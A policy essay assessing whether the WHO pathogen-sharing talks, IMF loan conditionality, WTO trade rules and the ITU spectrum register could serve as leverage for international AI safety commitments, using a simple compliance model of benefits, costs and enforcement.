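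Negotiators mainly disagree about what a company must sign before it gets the data. In December 2025 more than 80 developing countries submitted standard contracts that would make access conditional on sharing benefits, as Sassmannshausen and Cullinan (2026) report in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. These countries want manufacturers to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other producers. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, considers this "transactional approach" unsuited to getting good results, and complains that an ideologically driven annex is holding up the whole agreement.

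Developing countries see nothing wrong with treating the exchange as a transaction. Indonesia's delegate said in September that there was "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to", according to Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), from the South Centre, a think tank run jointly by developing countries, argues that the annex cannot bind states to share samples while companies choose whether to join. This argument is hard to answer on grounds of fairness, because under a voluntary scheme a country would owe its samples by treaty but receive vaccines only from the companies that chose to sign.

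*Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) compares the two sides' rival designs. In the African countries' "federated" model, virus samples and sequences stay in national or regional centres. Users register once and run their analysis where the data is, and only the results leave. A manufacturer must first accept the centre's terms and sign a contract with the WHO to donate 10 per cent of its products and sell another 10 per cent at cost. The EU's "hybrid" model also lets countries keep using open databases. Its binding obligations vary with the type of user and the seriousness of the emergency.

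Critics of the federated model worry that it would slow research. The African proposal cites a similar European system covering 22 countries that can answer queries in 5 to 30 minutes, but that figure doesn't include the time lawyers may need if each centre adds its own terms. The hybrid model's weakness is enforcement. Third World Network, a campaign group, objects that it would let people use sequences anonymously, and a system cannot collect from users it cannot identify.

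Neither model can stop data from getting out by other routes. During two outbreaks in 2026, Swiss researchers published a hantavirus sequence for anyone to use, while Ugandan and Congolese researchers restricted the Ebola sequences they shared, according to Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty*. Because viruses cross borders, one laboratory that publishes is enough to give every company what it needs. At the November round, Pakistan's delegate argued that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access", as Cullinan (2026) reports in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*. That is true, and large companies do value legal certainty, but it is doubtful that they value it enough to give up a fifth of their output in a pandemic.

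Knowledge Ecology International thinks this problem is fatal and proposes separating the two halves of the bargain. Governments would share pathogen data openly, but refuse to let any manufacturer register or sell pandemic products without a binding agreement with the WHO on access to them. A company that can find a sequence elsewhere still can't replace the European market, so q would be close to zero. The ozone treaty's trade restrictions similarly used market access as the incentive.

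The rule is politically difficult because the governments with the most valuable markets would have to hold up a vaccine that their own people were waiting for, and they would be tempted to waive it just when it mattered. It would also do nothing to make countries share their data. Developing countries would have to rely on European regulators instead of their own control of samples, the one bargaining chip that Indonesia used successfully. Given what happened in 2021, their reluctance is understandable.

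Negotiators have made some progress. The May 2026 decision to extend the talks directed members to develop legally binding contracts, and the EU has accepted, to a limited extent, that some products should be shared in emergencies short of a pandemic. Delegates also broadly accept that each genetic sequence can carry a permanent identifier, which is needed to trace its use. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports converging views in September on laboratories, databases and an advisory group, but no consensus. Negotiators have given less attention to financing. Some countries want companies to pay only for running the system, while others want payments that rise with sales. They have also not settled who would cover the start-up costs.

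### The WHO without the United States

*Pandemic treaty must secure rights for poorest* reports that the United States took no part in the final agreement after announcing that it was leaving the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The 1948 law that approved American membership allows the country to leave on a year's notice if it has paid its dues for the current year. The United States left owing about $260 million for 2024 and 2025, and the WHO has no way to collect.

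The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, mostly through voluntary contributions. The WHO had planned to spend $5.3 billion in 2026 and 2027, but its members approved $4.2 billion, a cut of about a fifth. They also agreed to raise assessed contributions by 20 per cent, according to the WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). The American share of those dues was 22 per cent. If the other members all pay the higher rate, their 78 per cent share will rise to about 94 per cent of what the whole membership owed before. Members had intended the increase to reduce the WHO's dependence on donors, but it roughly replaces the American dues and does not cover the lost voluntary money. The WHO has since cut more than a fifth of its staff.

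The United States is offering countries a rival exchange through bilateral agreements, in which governments receive American health aid and agree to share pathogen samples and data with it. *U.S. health aid meets resistance across Africa* (You, Gao and Xu, 2026) reports that Washington has signed these agreements with more than 30 countries since December 2025, for a total of $20 billion. The article comes from China's state news agency, which has an interest in emphasizing the resistance. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, writes in Health Policy Watch that such agreements can be "termites" in the structure that WHO members are trying to build, because they offer a way around obligations to everyone else.

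Judged only by the compliance condition, the American offer is stronger. Kenya is to receive about $1.6 billion over five years, or $320 million a year, which is more than eleven times what the influenza framework collects annually for the entire world. The money is also easy to withhold. *African Business* magazine found that payment depended on Kenyan health data leaving the country, so q should be close to zero. The weak point is p, which depends on one government whose aid policy can change with an election, as happened with the Green Climate Fund.

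Some governments have found the terms unacceptable. Ghana refused a five-year agreement that would have required 25 years of its citizens' health records. Zimbabwe withdrew because it would have had to hand over biological samples and data with no guarantee of receiving the resulting vaccines, the same complaint Indonesia made in 2007. Zambia shelved its agreement when the United States tied it to a deal on critical minerals. Countries that signed have not necessarily given up on the WHO's system, and a country can send the same virus to both the United States and the WHO. But a company that can obtain the virus through the United States has less need to sign a contract with the WHO.

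## The IMF: lending with conditions

The American health agreements attach strict conditions to money that an election could cut off. The IMF also sets strict conditions, but it has a large pool of money and does not rely on annual votes to refill it. Governments founded it in 1944, and it lends to members that are running out of the foreign currency they need for imports and debt payments.

### Money without taxes

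Each member deposits a quota based on the size of its economy. The quota also determines the member's votes and how much it can borrow. The IMF charges borrowers interest and pays interest to the members whose money it lends. Postelnyak (2025), in *How Does the IMF Finance Itself?*, describes the IMF as "a credit union for countries". Members count their deposits among their own reserves, so paying in is not ordinary budget spending. At the end of 2023, quotas made up 49 per cent of the IMF's resources, a standing credit line with 40 participants made up 37 per cent, and loans promised by 42 creditors made up 14 per cent. The IMF could lend about $932 billion in all (IMF, 2023).

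Legislatures still have a say in increases to the IMF's capital. In 2010 members agreed to raise their quotas, but the increase took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it. In December 2023 they agreed on a further increase of 50 per cent. The United States had not ratified it by April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2026), a group that monitors the IMF critically. In October the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still seeking approval from Congress, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026).

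The IMF pays its running costs out of its earnings. In the 2025 financial year it earned roughly $4.5 billion and spent $1.4 billion, according to the IMF paper *The Fund's Income Position for FY 2025*. About $1.6 billion of the income came from surcharges, the extra interest on unusually large or long-lasting loans, so the countries in the deepest trouble paid more than the IMF cost to run. It expected net income of about $2.5 billion the following year, Reuters reported.

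That surplus is within the range that Curl estimated for a body sharing AI's benefits. But the IMF needs reserves against bad loans, and it cannot freely spend the rest. In 2024 members agreed to use about $8 billion of its resources to subsidise loans to poor countries. The IMF has to distribute this money to all its members and ask them to give it back. It needs assurances covering 90 per cent of the money, and by March 2026 it still did not have them, according to the IMF's *2026 Update of Resource Adequacy of the Poverty Reduction and Growth Trust* (2026).

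The IMF can also create a kind of money, the special drawing right (SDR), a reserve asset that members can exchange with one another for dollars, euros or other major currencies. Members pay nothing to receive SDRs but pay interest if they spend them. A new allocation needs 85 per cent of the total vote, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, has a veto, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *What are Special Drawing Rights (SDRs)?* (2021). The IMF has made only four allocations. The latest and largest, in August 2021, was worth $650 billion.

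The American share of that allocation was $113.3 billion. The US Treasury explained at the time that US law lets it support an allocation without new legislation if the American share stays below the country's quota. Under that rule, the total could have reached about $680 billion before Congress had to vote.

SDRs go to members in proportion to their quotas, so low-income countries received only about $21 billion of the 2021 allocation, according to the IMF (2021), although for some that was as much as 6 per cent of GDP. Every member gets its share whatever its policies, so q equals p in the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, and an allocation cannot by itself secure any commitment.

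### How a loan with conditions works

A government that needs a loan negotiates a programme with IMF staff and sets out its commitments in a letter of intent. The executive board, whose directors represent the member countries, then approves the loan and usually releases a first instalment. The strictest conditions are performance criteria, which are numerical targets such as a ceiling on the budget deficit. Indicative targets are also numerical but less strict, and structural benchmarks are reforms such as a new tax law.

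The board reviews progress, often every six months, and pays the next instalment when it completes the review. If a government misses a performance criterion, the board can grant a waiver if the miss was small or temporary, or if the government is correcting it. Missed benchmarks do not need a waiver, but the board considers them when it judges the programme as a whole, according to the IMF.

Bangladesh's $4.7 billion programme, which the board approved in January 2023, came with 20 conditions. According to The Daily Star's *Govt commits to 20 IMF conditions*, only two were performance criteria: a minimum level of foreign reserves and a budget deficit of at most 3.3 per cent of GDP. A later instalment stalled for months, largely because the government was reluctant to let its exchange rate move more freely. The government agreed to do so in May 2025, and the board released about $1.3 billion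 in June.

### Whether the conditions change behaviour

IMF programmes often end early. The IMF economists Michael Mussa and Miguel Savastano (1999) examined 615 programmes approved between 1973 and 1997 and found that more than a third had paid out less than half of the money. Some of those countries had recovered and did not need the rest, but many had missed their conditions. An IMF review found that by 2005 permanent interruptions had become rarer, but temporary ones had not, and the board was waiving structural conditions as often as before. IMF staff later judged about three-quarters of the programmes from 2011 to 2017 at least partly successful.

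These figures show that the IMF does withhold money, which the IAEA rarely did. They are weaker evidence that the threat changes what governments do, because a government that signs may have wanted the reforms anyway. Anna Ivanova and colleagues (2003), also at the IMF, compared 170 programmes from the 1990s. They found that domestic politics, such as powerful interest groups and unstable governments, largely determined whether a country carried out its programme, and that the conditions and the effort of IMF staff made little difference.

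The IMF is also more lenient with some countries than with others. The political scientist Randall Stone (2004) studied 53 African countries between 1990 and 2000 and found that the IMF enforced conditions less rigorously on those with influence over rich patrons, such as those that received a lot of American aid or belonged to a postcolonial grouping. He concluded that the exchange of loans for reform lacked credibility because donor governments stepped in to protect their clients.

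A country's economic troubles may affect both its alliances and its loan terms, which makes such studies hard to interpret. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland (2015) therefore looked at the temporary seats on the UN Security Council, which rotate every two years for reasons that mostly have little to do with a country's finances. In up to 314 programmes with 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, governments holding a seat received about 30 per cent fewer conditions. Dreher and Nathan Jensen (2007) examined 206 letters of intent from 38 countries and found that governments that voted with the United States in the UN General Assembly also received fewer conditions, especially before elections.

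The number of conditions is a crude measure, since one hard condition can matter more than ten easy ones. But the studies agree despite using different methods, and *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, published by Boston University, reaches the same conclusion about countries aligned with Western shareholders. A country that expects its allies to protect it has a high q, and so less reason to comply.

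### Climate, pandemics and a promise of $100 billion

After the 2021 allocation, the G20 countries promised to pass $100 billion of SDRs on to poorer states. By January 2022 governments had pledged $45 billion, according to ECDPM (2022), a European think tank. China had offered about a quarter of its allocation, Britain and France a fifth each, and Japan less than a tenth. Pledges reached $100 billion in mid-2023, but that included some $21 billion from the United States that Congress still had to approve. Most of the pledges were loans, because central banks wanted to keep counting the SDRs as reserves. Poorer countries therefore got access to cheaper credit, which was worth much less to them than $100 billion.

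Part of the money went to a new Resilience and Sustainability Trust, which the board approved in April 2022 with a target of at least $45 billion, according to The Star's *IMF board approves new trust for climate change issues* (2022). It lends for reforms that address climate change or prepare for pandemics, and countries have 20 years to repay. The IMF links each instalment to a specific reform, so a country that skips a reform loses that instalment. The proposed UN AI fund's performance-based grants would work similarly.

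The sums involved limit what this can achieve. Suppose a country borrows $100 million from the trust at 2.5 per cent when private lenders would charge 8 per cent. The saving over the life of the loan is worth about $47 million in today's money. If the loan covers ten reforms, the country gains less than $5 million per reform, which may be enough to persuade a ministry to write a regulation but not a government to give up an industry.

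The trust has also been slower than planned. According to the Euro-Mediterranean Economists Association's *IMF must bolster the Resilience and Sustainability Trust*, it had 18 programmes by March 2024, while the IMF had expected an average of 33 active ones a year, and none of the 18 dealt with pandemics. Jordan's programme included pandemic measures the following year. A shortage of money did not cause the delay, since the trust has enough to meet expected demand until at least 2028.

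One reason for the slow start is that a country must have an ordinary IMF programme before it can borrow from the trust. The IMF's evaluation office found that this is one of the trust's "most contested features", according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026). Critics object that it ties climate work to budget cuts. The IMF (2026) reports that its board completed its reviews of both of Liberia's programmes on the same day in September 2026. The link also makes the benefit less certain, which lowers p, because a country can carry out every climate reform and still lose the money if its budget deficit is too large. An AI programme on this model would have the same flaw, since a country whose AI safety agency did its job could still lose the money because its finance ministry had missed a target.

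### What the IMF does on AI

The IMF's work on AI so far consists of research and advice. In 2024 it published an AI Preparedness Index, which scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The IMF's managing director, Georgieva (2026), writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income ones. The index measures how ready a country is to use AI, not whether anyone tests dangerous models.

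IMF economists estimate that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide and 60 per cent in advanced economies. In Asia and the Pacific, demand for workers in the most exposed occupations has already fallen by about 10 per cent. Georgieva expects AI to add perhaps half a percentage point to annual growth over the next decade, but warns that it could increase inequality and shrink the tax base.

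The IMF reviews the economic policies of its members, usually every year, whether or not they borrow. It completed 133 such reviews in the 2025 financial year, according to its *International Monetary Fund Annual Report 2025* (2025). Its most recent review of the United States was in April 2026. AI is among the topics under discussion as the IMF decides what these reviews should cover, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *New from BWC* (2026). The reviews provide no funding, so the IMF can only advise and publish its conclusions.

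The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, has made even public statements about AI difficult. Reuters reported that the October 2025 chair's statement from the IMF's steering committee listed advances in AI among members' concerns. A year later in Bangkok, the United States pressed other members to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. The final text, reported in The Straits Times' *IMF members call for more support amid war shocks, 'advanced intelligence' risks* (2026), refers only to "advanced intelligence technologies" but warns that their uncertain effects could make economies more vulnerable.

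The disagreement went beyond the name. Erin Browne, a senior US Treasury official, complained that the IMF was too fixated on risks and should give more weight to opportunities such as AI, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief says AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards* (2026). Georgieva called for safeguards, but she thought governments were badly placed to regulate such a fast-moving industry and favoured self-regulation with input from the main AI countries. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the same panel that testing should not be completely voluntary.

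### Whether AI safety conditions would fit

The IMF's rules could allow some conditions on AI. Its conditions normally concern its core areas, which are economic stability, monetary, fiscal and exchange rate policy, and the financial system. Its guidelines allow other conditions if it explains in more detail why they are critical to the programme. The IMF took up climate through a similar argument, that climate damage affects a country's economic stability.

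The same argument would cover some AI risks. Georgieva points out that AI speeds up cyberattacks, and that an attack on payments or bank deposits could start a wider loss of confidence. The IMF could reasonably ask a borrower to test its banks' defences. A condition that a country let inspectors examine its AI models would be much harder to justify, unless the government could show a direct link to its ability to repay. Georgieva has promised financial support only "within our core macroeconomic mandate". Bessent wants the IMF to cut lower-value work to make room for any new priority, and his example was the Resilience and Sustainability Trust, the nearest precedent for an AI facility.

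A more basic objection is that the United States and China, where companies build nearly all frontier models, do not borrow from the IMF. In October 2025, 86 countries owed it money, including 18 of the 26 poorest, according to Nahida (2026) of the charity Christian Aid. The United States has had only two IMF arrangements since it joined in 1945, both in the 1960s. Loan conditions therefore give the IMF no hold over the United States or China, and creating new SDRs for AI would need American votes.

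Supporters of a role for the IMF could answer that borrowers will matter more as AI spreads. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a letter of intent for a data centre project worth up to $25 billion in Argentina, the IMF's largest debtor. A borrower that hosts a lot of computing power could agree to report who uses it. The IMF already has the money, the regular reviews and the practice of stopping payment that the climate funds mostly lack. It may well be the strongest existing institution for commitments like this.

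The IMF's leverage is temporary. Liberia's ordinary programme lasts 40 months, and a promise about dangerous AI would need to last much longer. A country that recovers can repay its loan and ignore the conditions, and one that is still in trouble can sometimes borrow elsewhere. China lent about $240 billion in emergency finance to 22 countries between 2008 and 2021, according to Sebastian Horn and colleagues (2023).

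Argentina also shows how the political problem could recur. In July 2025 it missed its target for foreign reserves, but the IMF's board granted a waiver and released about $2 billion. The rest of the programme was going well, which may be enough to explain the waiver, but Argentina's president was also a close ally of President Trump. If Argentina later broke a promise to report on an American company's data centre, the IMF would need its board's support to act, and the United States has the largest share of votes on that board.

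## The WTO and the ITU: access to markets and radio spectrum

The IMF loses its leverage over a country that repays its loans. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the ITU have almost nothing to lend. The WTO's budget was about 205 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025, and the ITU's is CHF 160 million for 2026. But the two bodies administer the rules on access to foreign markets and clear radio frequencies, which countries need for as long as they trade or run phone networks.

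### Market access and the right to retaliate

Each of the WTO's 166 members has a schedule of the highest tariff it may charge on each product. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, it must normally charge all other members the same rate, so a country that joins can sell to all of them on terms that larger economies negotiated for themselves. Existing members decide by consensus whether to admit a newcomer and can demand changes first. China negotiated for 15 years before it joined in 2001.

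The WTO pays nothing for this benefit, because its members supply it by keeping their tariffs low. The value of p in the compliance condition, (p − q) × B > C, therefore depends on whether governments keep their promises to one another. That value has fallen since 2025, when the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners well above the limits it had agreed to at the WTO.

A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules must first try to settle the dispute through talks. After 60 days it can ask for a panel of trade experts. If the panel finds a breach and the losing government does not correct it in a reasonable time, the complainant can ask permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's exports. Members can refuse only by consensus, which would have to include the complainant, so permission is practically automatic. Arbitrators set the amount,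 which may not exceed the trade the complainant has lost.

Large economies can make good use of the WTO's right to retaliate, but small ones often can't. In 2019 arbitrators let the United States put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year over subsidies to Airbus, and a year later they let the EU put tariffs on $4 billion of American goods over subsidies to Boeing. Antigua and Barbuda won the right to retaliate by $21 million a year against an American ban on its online gambling companies, but tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt its own shoppers, so the arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights instead. It has never done so, and the dispute remains unsettled. Brazil threatened similar action against American patents in a dispute over cotton subsidies, and the United States agreed in 2010 to pay Brazilian cotton growers $147 million a year until the two governments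 settled.

The cap on retaliation keeps trade wars small, but it can also let a state profit from breaking a rule. Suppose a state gains 30 from a breach, its partner loses 20 in exports, and the partner's retaliation costs the state the same 20. The state is still 10 better off. The cap would work much worse for an AI safety promise. A dangerous training run in one country would not reduce other countries' exports, so the permitted retaliation would be zero.

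### TRIPS: patents in exchange for trade

The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), concluded in 1994 with the WTO's other founding treaties, is the best example of governments exchanging market access for a commitment on another subject. At the time, dozens of countries, including India and Brazil, did not grant patents on medicines, and their manufacturers sold cheap copies of Western drugs. TRIPS required 20-year patents in nearly every field of technology. In return, rich countries promised to end their quotas on imported clothing and textiles over ten years and to reduce protection for their farmers.

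Developing countries could not accept the WTO's market access and refuse TRIPS, its agreement on intellectual property, because the founding treaties came as a single package. The United States and the EU also withdrew from the older trade treaty, so a country that stayed out of the WTO would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets. Richard Steinberg (2002), a legal scholar, treats this move as the moment when bargaining gave way to power. The United States had already put tariffs on Brazilian goods in 1988 over drug patents, and some governments accepted TRIPS partly in the hope that common rules would protect them from more such tariffs.

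The exchange succeeded in changing laws. The United States won a case against India over patent applications in 1998, and India amended its law the next year and began granting patents on medicines in 2005. The benefit to developing countries is less clear. The World Bank estimated in 2002 that full application of TRIPS would bring American patent holders about $19 billion more a year, net of what Americans paid to others, while most developing countries would pay out more than they received.

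The trade concessions came late. Importing countries left 49 per cent of the textile trade under the old quota system until the last day, 1 January 2005, and the United States and the EU then put temporary limits on Chinese clothing. China and Bangladesh gained a great deal from the end of the quotas. Smaller exporters that had relied on a guaranteed share lost orders to them.

The least developed members need not apply most of TRIPS until 2034, so for now their C is close to zero. Under Article 66.2, developed countries also "shall provide incentives" to their companies and institutions to transfer technology to these members. Suerie Moon, who criticised the American health agreements, studied the reports that developed countries filed on this duty between 1999 and 2007. Many countries had filed none. Of the 292 programmes reported, 31 per cent targeted the least developed members, and only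 22 per cent both targeted them and involved any technology transfer.

Article 66.2 has the same defect as the nuclear treaty's promise of civilian help, since it sets no amount and no deadline. A panel can tell whether a country grants 20-year patents, but it would struggle to judge whether a tax break in Denmark has given Malawi enough technology. None of the poorest members has ever brought a case under Article 66.2. A similarly worded promise to share AI know-how would probably be just as hard to enforce.

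### Appeals to an empty court

The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, needs three members to decide a case. The United States complained that its judges were inventing obligations and began blocking appointments in 2017. The body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, and it now has none. WTO governments can't adopt a ruling while an appeal against it is pending, so a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing, and the complainant never gets permission to retaliate. Indonesia did this in 2022 after the EU won a case against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

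Suppose a state would gain 30 by breaking a rule and lose 70 if others retaliated. If it thinks the chance of retaliation is 0.5, it expects to lose 35, which is more than it would gain, so it complies. If it thinks the chance is 0.4, it expects to lose only 28, so it breaks the rule.

The threat has not disappeared altogether. Several dozen members, including the EU, China, Japan and Britain, have agreed to take appeals to arbitrators instead, and in 2025 the EU won a patent case against China this way. Neither the United States nor India has joined them. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when a country blocks a ruling by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on restoring the appeals system since December 2024.

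Members still use committees to press one another. Between 1995 and May 2026 they raised 241 concerns in the council that oversees trade in goods, and 35 per cent of these, or about 84, reportedly ended in a full or partial solution, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). That is a fair result for talk alone, but most of the concerns are about customs rules and import licences.

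### The end of the ban on digital duties

In 1998 WTO members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, a category that includes software and video, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). On a broad reading, the category also includes subscriptions to foreign chatbots. Members renewed this moratorium at most of their ministerial conferences, which are held roughly every two years. They failed to renew it at the fourteenth, in Yaoundé in March 2026, and it expired.

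The moratorium was always legally weak. Jose (2026), in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, explains that ministers adopted it outside the WTO's enforceable agreements, so nobody could bring a case or retaliate over a breach. It lapsed after failed conferences in 1999 and 2003, but members still agreed on its substance and later restored it. Even so, no government charged duties on electronic transmissions, probably more because they are hard to collect than because of the moratorium. Indonesia created a tariff category for digital goods and argued that the ban covered only the transmission, not the content.

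Developing countries had come to doubt the bargain. In 2019 Rashmi Banga, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, estimated that they were giving up about $10 billion a year in tariff revenue. OECD economists replied that the sums were small and that duties would raise costs for the countries' own firms. In Yaoundé, Brazil and Türkiye wanted a two-year renewal, while the United States, which had first sought a permanent one, insisted on nearly five years. Türkiye said in May that it would no longer block a temporary extension, but Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the moratorium remained lapsed in October.

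The disagreement over digital duties also stalled a plan to reform the WTO, because ministers had made its adoption conditional on a deal over the duties, IISD reports. Delegates from Africa, Asia and South America who spoke to Third World Network blamed the American negotiating strategy. That is only partly fair, since Washington had moved further from its opening position than Brazil had. Linking issues in this way gives countries more reasons to agree, but it also adds ways for talks to fail. Anyone who proposes to tie AI access to AI safety in a body that works by consensus should expect both effects.

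According to SUFE's *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*, a second moratorium was due to expire at the same time, and ministers sent it back to Geneva as well. It had prevented TRIPS complaints over measures that break no rule but deprive another member of benefits it expected. Without it, a government that lawfully overrides a drug patent can be less sure that nobody will challenge it.

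Groups of willing countries have filled part of the gap. Sixty-seven members are putting an e-commerce agreement into effect among themselves, with a permanent ban on duties, and 23 members made a separate pledge that took effect on 8 May. The larger group wants the WTO to recognise its agreement, but that requires every member's consent, and Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports on the objections in July. In October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, for agreeing to act as the agreement's depositary, while the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026). If members block an agreement that places no obligations on outsiders, they would be unlikely to approve one that put outsiders at a disadvantage for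 unsafe AI.

### Whether customs officers could enforce AI safety

The ozone treaty's members banned trade in CFCs with outsiders. A similar measure for AI, such as a tariff or import ban aimed only at countries that break their safety commitments, would violate the most-favoured-nation rule in trade law unless an exception covered it.

The general exceptions allow measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided a government does not apply them in an arbitrary or discriminatory way. The most useful precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles. In 1998 the Appellate Body faulted the ban because American officials had negotiated with some countries and not others, and had insisted on one method of protection. The United States then offered talks to all the countries and accepted methods of comparable effect, and in 2001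 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban. A ban on AI products from countries without adequate testing could probably be upheld if the government followed the same steps. The government would also have to show that the danger was real and that no milder measure would be enough, which would be easier for a model that had helped someone attack a hospital than for a risk that experts still dispute.

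The security exception is broader. It allows any action that a member "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a war or "other emergency in international relations". In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a panel ruled that WTO panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects this and holds that each government decides for itself. When panels ruled in 2022 that its steel tariffs did not qualify, it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, so the rulings have not taken effect. A government that blocks foreign AI on security grounds therefore faces little legal risk, even if it invents the danger to protect its own companies.

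Another route would be to change the most-favoured-nation principle itself, and at the October meeting the United States repeated that reforming it is one of its priorities. Changing it would make it easier to offer better terms to countries with good AI safety records. It would also let large importers attach any other condition they liked, and smaller countries would lose the part of WTO membership they value most.

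In practice, customs officers can stop a crate of chips, whose export governments already control, but they can't stop someone from downloading a model. Regulators have more success with the companies that sell access to models. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the EU can fine those that break the rules. For a company that wants European customers, q is low. But the EU does this alone, and it can't reach free copies that nobody sells. Some trade agreements also limit access to source code. The one between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars governments from demanding it as a condition of sale, though a regulator may ask for it in a specific investigation.

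### A union whose members choose their own bills

Unlike the UN itself, the ITU, a UN agency with 194 member states, lets each state decide how many contributory units to pay. A unit costs CHF 318,000 a year, and states have chosen just under 356, which yields CHF 113.2 million a year, according to the ITU's *Biennial budget of the Union for 2026-2027* (2025). The United States has long chosen 30 units, or about CHF 9.5 million. This is 8 per cent of what member states pay, whereas its share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent. The poorest countries may choose a sixteenth of a unit, just under CHF 20,000.

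Member states' contributions cover about 69 per cent of the ITU's budget. Companies, universities and other non-state members pay another CHF 16.7 million a year, and fees for processing satellite filings bring in CHF 14.5 million. Because states choose their own contributions, they have less reason to resent them or fall behind, but they can also choose to pay little. The ITU's governing Council agreed in 2025 to leave the contributory unit unchanged and asked for ideas on how to review it, according to the ITU's *Methodology for review and revision of the contributory unit* (2026).

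### Protection for those who register

Two transmitters that use the same frequency in the same place can ruin each other's signals. The Radio Regulations, a treaty that the ITU administers, address this with a register. A government that plans a satellite files the satellite's frequencies and orbit with the ITU, which publishes them. The government then negotiates with any other government whose existing networks the satellite might disrupt. If the plan follows the rules, the ITU records it, and every other member must avoid causing harmful interference to the satellite. A government may let a network operate outside the rules, but the network must not interfere with registered networks, and the government cannot complain if they interfere with it.

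The benefit here is other people's respect for the entry, so the ITU can withhold it without any loss to itself by leaving the entry out. A commercial operator that registers is almost certain to be protected, and one that doesn't has little to show its investors, so p is high and q is low. C is also small, because an operator wants to avoid interference anyway. None of the cash funds has all three of these advantages.

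The system also shares benefits to a limited extent. Early filers were taking the best positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, so in 1988 members reserved at least one position for every country. Many countries have never used theirs, because a satellite and its launch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A legal right to computing power or frontier models could go unused in the same way.

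Registering satellite plans with the ITU is cheap, which encourages governments to claim more than they need. In the late 1980s Tonga filed for more than a dozen geostationary positions, kept six after protests, and leased them out. Filings for low-orbit constellations are far larger. Andrew Falle and colleagues (2023) counted plans for more than a million satellites in filings made between 2017 and 2022, including some 327,000 from Rwanda. In December 2025 a Chinese institute filed for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each.

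Members tightened the rules in 2019. An operator must now launch a tenth of its constellation within nine years of filing, half within 12 and all within 14, or its entry shrinks to match what it has launched. For the Chinese filing, the first deadline would require about 19,300 satellites. Before that deadline, a filing that nobody intends to complete can still complicate other operators' plans. In its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), the United States asked that year's conference to adopt a resolution on "transparency, predictability, and efficiency" in handling filings.

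The register works much less well against governments that interfere on purpose. In 2024 the 12-member board that interprets the Radio Regulations examined interference, apparently from sites in Russia, with satellites used by France, Sweden and other European countries. The board asked Russia to stop, and Russia denied responsibility. The ITU cannot fine anyone, and its constitution gives members wide freedom over military radio. Russia's satellites stayed in the register and kept their protection, so for Russia q was about as high as p.

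Iran complained to the ITU that Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, was operating there without a licence, which the ITU's treaty forbids. The ITU's board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had submitted the network's filings, to have the terminals switched off. The terminals kept working, and many Iranians were glad because Starlink let them get around censorship. But the case shows that the ITU cannot make a company comply when its home government is content with what it does.

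### The ITU's work on AI

The ITU's mandate on AI is narrow. Its member states adopted Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), at their plenipotentiary conference, which meets every four years to set the union's direction. The resolution confines the ITU's AI work largely to AI that makes networks more efficient and networks that support AI.

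In practice the ITU also does a lot of work on AI. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists over 100 AI activities and more than 470 standards and related publications, finished or in preparation. The ITU helps run the UN's AI talks and scientific panel, and it offers courses on AI governance and a shared platform with computing power and data. Its yearly AI for Good summit, held alongside the WSIS Forum, drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries in 2026, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The training is small in scale, however, with one project financed by Japan teaching 253 people from 16 countries in 2025. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that a resolution from the ITU's 2025 development conference adds technical assistance for poorer countries.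 The ITU secretariat has asked for more money to keep up.

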